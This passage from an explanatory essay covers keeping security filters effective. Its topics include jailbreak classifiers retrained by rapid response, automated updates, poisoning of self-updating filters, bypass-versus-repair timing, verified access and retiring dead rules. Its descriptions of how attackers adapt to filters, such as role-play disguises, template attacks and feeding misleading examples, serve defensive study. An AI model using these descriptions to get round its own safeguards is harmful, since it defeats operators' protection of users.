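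Publishing a filter rule helps attackers get around it, just as reading repaired code can help them get around a software repair. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs. In one round, a repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and found another way in.

An operator can also publish what a filter is for without publishing how it decides. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic listed the kinds of cybersecurity work its classifiers should block or allow. The list puts incident response and log analysis among the benign uses, so an investigator whose logs trigger a block can tell it is probably a mistake. An attacker learns little from the list about which wording would pass.

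### Updating faster

Users can sometimes see attackers and rule-writers responding to each other in the amount of spam they receive. McMaster University's *Spam Cycles* tells staff and students to expect more spam as spammers learn to avoid the filter's clues, then less when SpamAssassin's rules change. The page gives no figures.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a filter for AI prompts could learn from a few attacks. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example with different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on these imitations and harmless prompts. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6%, and that of variants the filter had not seen fell by 93.6%.

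The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the researchers retrained the filter without imitations and 1.3% when they used the full set. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, though the training and test prompts came from the same collection, which probably helped keep the increase small.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching patterns, which are quick to produce and closer to base-rate heuristics. Patterns based on one example of each strategy reduced the success of the known strategies more than fifteenfold. They did much worse than the retrained filter on variants, because attackers can easily get around a rule that matches the form of an attack.

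Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. They also fixed the variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who knew the retraining method might design attacks around it. They add that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can do great damage, since the repair comes after the first successful attack.

Later systems have automated more of the process. After about two updates, the filter in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) learned to stop simple attacks built from templates. It took longer to learn to stop more complex attacks, and often never stopped them as reliably.

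*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs two of the researchers. Once staff confirm that an attack is getting through and supply at least 30 examples, the system writes about 4,000 training examples, roughly half of them harmless, and retrains the filter. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

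Harmless examples matter in an update because a hurried fix can create a new base-rate heuristic. Before Sangfor updated its filter for attacks disguised as role-play, the filter caught 97.4% of these attacks but flagged 66.9% of harmless role-play, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The update included harmless role-play, for the same reason that developers train malware classifiers on packed benign files. Afterwards, the filter caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts, a ratio of about 57.

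Attackers can target automatic updates by feeding the filter misleading examples. Ming and colleagues kept the step in which a person confirms each threat because it makes the system hard to poison this way. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that omits this step and updates itself from public collections of jailbreaks and newly published research. This saves staff time, but the filter can learn from those sources only about attacks that have already been published.

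### The race between repair and adaptation

As before, if finding a bypass takes *b* hours and repairs take *r*, a filter is open for a share *r*/(*b* + *r*) of the time. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The table combines that figure with Sangfor's repair times, although the two come from different systems.

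| Repair time | Open if a bypass takes 6 hours | Open if a bypass takes 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 65 hours, by hand | 92% | 52% |
| 16 hours, automated | 73% | 21% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 3% |

When a repair takes 16 hours, making the next bypass ten times harder to find helps slightly more than cutting the repair time to two hours. The operator therefore gains a lot from repairs that stop a whole class of attacks.

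*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) puts numbers on this. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each equally likely to turn up next, and each repair stops only the attack that prompted it. The expected number of discoveries before the operator has repaired everything is

$$N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

because towards the end nearly every discovery is one that the operator has already dealt with. For 100 attacks, that is about 519 discoveries. If the attacks fall into ten equal groups and each repair stops a whole group, it takes about 29. The model assumes a finite list of attacks, and a group that seldom turns up can remain open for a long time.

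Narrow repairs have failed in practice, at least in software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent had changed the code. These rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials.

Broad repairs take longer. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a fundamental weakness may require new techniques and take weeks to months to fix. An operator may need a quick repair to stop the known attack and a slower one to stop similar attacks.

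### Adding points instead of blocking

A rule too weak to block mail on its own can still contribute to a score. Suppose three rules add 2.5 points each, so any two reach SpamAssassin's default threshold of 5. Each fires on 60% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and their errors are independent.

| | Spam caught | Legitimate mail marked |
|---|---|---|
| One rule that blocks alone | 60% | 5% |
| Three rules, any two needed | 64.8% | 0.7% |
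| The same filters after spammers drop one rule's feature | 0% with one rule, 36% with three | 5% with one rule, at most 0.7% with three |

Scoring reduces both kinds of error here. Mail from a person whose program encodes every message gets 2.5 points and stays below the threshold, while mail from a spammer who stops encoding can still reach 5 points on the other two rules. The filter catches less spam when spammers adapt, but it doesn't fail all at once.

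Scores also let the operator give each rule the influence it deserves. If the rules' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a message is spam by the likelihood ratio of every rule that fires. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{new odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i \log(\text{likelihood ratio}_i)$$

The formula leaves out the small amount of evidence from rules that do not fire. Under it, a rule with a likelihood ratio of 3 should add about 28% as many points as SpamAssassin's invalid-date rule, which has a ratio of 53. A rule that fires equally often on spam and legitimate mail should add no points, because its ratio is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

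The main weakness is the assumption that the rules are independent. If all three rules fire on the same 5% of legitimate mail, the false-positive rate stays at 5%. An attacker can also get a message below the threshold by removing just enough of the suspicious features that are easiest to change.

### Looking inside the encoding

A filter that can decode an encoded block has little need to penalise the encoding, because it can apply its usual checks to the original text or file. People who encode messages for innocent reasons then no longer trigger an alarm, and attackers gain nothing by encoding. Google's document scanner for Gmail deobfuscates scripts before classifying them, and the slower analysis that unpacks suspicious programs works the same way. Decoding takes computing time, and the operator has to write and maintain a decoder for each format.

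Retraining cannot help a filter read text it has no decoder for. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) argued that spammers had mostly stopped trying to confuse the part of a filter that learns and were instead attacking its parser, which splits a message into words or other features. The learning part changes with each user's mail, but the parser follows the same fixed rules in every copy, so spammers can find its weaknesses by trial and error. If the parser cannot read the text in a picture, the filter learns nothing about that text from more such pictures labelled as spam.

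Zdziarski proposed a parser that also learns, by trying different ways of dividing a message and keeping the ones that produce features strongly associated with spam or with legitimate mail. He gave a few examples from real mail but no error rates.

No parser can read properly encrypted data without the key. An operator can sometimes run an encrypted program on an isolated machine and watch what it does, but an encrypted document can't be read until someone supplies the key. Files the filter cannot decode still have to pass or fail on their outward features, so decoding reduces reliance on the base-rate heuristic but does not eliminate it. The operator should measure the false-positive rate again for these files, because the people who send encrypted files differ from those who send encoded ones.

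### Limiting how much can pass

In *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*, Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) measured how much hidden data could be passing through DNS, so they did not need to know what the data looked like. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and almost every network has to allow lookups. Malware inside a company can send data out by looking up names in a domain the attacker controls, because the attacker's server receives every name.

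A base-rate heuristic might flag very long names. On one day at a US national laboratory, only 0.2% of lookups used names of 100 characters or more, but that came to 76,523. Backup services, music players and antivirus products produced long names that looked random. The researchers concluded that neither length nor encoding would separate attacks from this traffic.

Their method calculates an upper limit on the amount of information in each computer's lookups to each domain. It compresses the sequence of names losslessly with several programs and takes the smallest result. It does the same for the timing and type of the lookups, then adds the three figures. Repetition adds little to the total because it compresses well, but lossless compression cannot remove new information, however the attacker encoded it. In tests with known amounts of hidden data, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

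If the total reaches 4 kilobytes in a day, an analyst investigates the domain. If the analyst judges it harmless, the system doesn't report it again. In networks where the researchers could see individual computers, this produced one or two investigations a week on average. A simpler detector that added up the length of all the names raised 200 times as many alerts.

Nearly all the alarms were still false. At the three sites that best matched the intended use, the method flagged 833 domains in total over several years. Two were hidden channels that laboratory staff had set up to get free Wi-Fi, and four involved malware. Analysts could not classify another 41. A precision of around 1% was tolerable because there were few alarms and most took little time to dismiss.

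The limit affects attackers even if they know about it. At just under 4 kilobytes a day, a 10-megabyte file would take about seven years to send through one domain. An attacker with 100 domains could send it in 25 days. Paxson and colleagues acknowledge that spreading data over many domains or infected computers would evade their method. A password would fit well within one day's limit. Lowering the limit to 256 bytes would catch smaller leaks but produce about 50 times as many domains to inspect.

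Capacity limits therefore work best against attacks that need volume. Anthropic relies on a similar assumption about weapons, that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It says its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough.

### Verified access

The text of a request often doesn't show who sent it, so some companies now check who the sender is. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argued for giving trusted defenders more capable AI than the general public. One of its schemes would start with organisations that are especially important to digital security. It would check their identities and might restrict AI skills they don't need, such as biology.

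Whether a blocking rule is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In the daily example, blocking is worthwhile if a miss is at least 125 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks are 100 times rarer among vetted users, the same rule is worthwhile for them only if a miss is at least 12,500 times as bad. An operator who considers a miss 500 times as bad should therefore apply the rule to the public but not to vetted users.

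Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved security professionals classifiers that block less, in three tiers called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Its similar Life Sciences Verification Program loosens the biology safeguards on several models for professionals in that field. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reduces classifier refusals for approved defenders, though some refusals remain, according to its help page. For individuals, OpenAI checks identity and the use of hardware security keys, which are small devices that confirm a login.

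Delay is a serious problem in an emergency. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and the reply may be a request for more information. The attack on Hugging Face lasted five days. An organisation therefore has to enrol before it needs the access, and small organisations with no security staff are the least likely to have done so.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. Under its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic normally has to retain users' data, and people can review automated safety flags, although some organisations are exempt. Investigators handling stolen passwords or a client's confidential files may find this unacceptable.

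Some legitimate users cannot qualify. Anthropic classes finding flaws for rewards as high-risk work, but individuals who do it for a living can apply only for the Defense tier. Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation with the US government. An honest researcher could be refused because of their country.

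Approved accounts are more valuable to steal because their filters are looser. Anthropic requires stronger login security from approved users and pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials from exempt organisations. The benefit of verification depends on attacks staying rare among approved accounts, so the operator has to keep measuring how common they are after approval.

### Recognising a dead rule

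The operator cannot tell from alarm counts alone whether attackers have adapted or given up, so it also needs to test the rule on new attacks collected independently of its alarms. Spam traps, bounty reports and red-team exercises can supply these attacks. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past traffic to look for jailbreaks that its live filters missed.

| True alarms | Hits on fresh attacks | Precision | Likely cause | Response |
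|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Steady | Falling | Fewer attacks | Keep the rule if it still pays |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Attackers have dropped the feature | Cut its points or retire it |
| Steady | Steady | Falling | More benign content has the feature | Narrow the rule or cut its points |

The attacks used to test a filter have to change over time. Cunningham and colleagues found that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit a filter to a limited set of cases, and they recommend having people attack it regularly as well. They also recommend testing the whole system, because a software fault can disable a filter whose rules are still good.

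*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical AI developer could use such tests to decide when to repair a filter or restrict access. A red team keeps attacking the filter after release and records how long each success takes. The developer uses those times to estimate the risk of serious misuse, and has to act before the estimate passes a limit set in advance. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay. A falling price would suggest that the filter was getting easier to beat.

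The break-even ratio gives a simpler test for a single rule. Suppose a rule raises 10,000 false alarms a day and the operator considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule is worth keeping only if it stops at least 20 attacks a day that the rest of the filter would miss, which is 20% of attacks if 100 arrive daily. If the rule misses all of 30 randomly chosen recent attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that it catches fewer than 10%, and should retire it.

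An operator can retire a rule without deleting it by setting its score to zero and continuing to log its hits. The rule then no longer harms legitimate users, but its hits still show whether attackers have returned to the feature. The SpamAssassin releases that Calais Guerra and colleagues tested let some very old spam through, probably because rules had been deleted.
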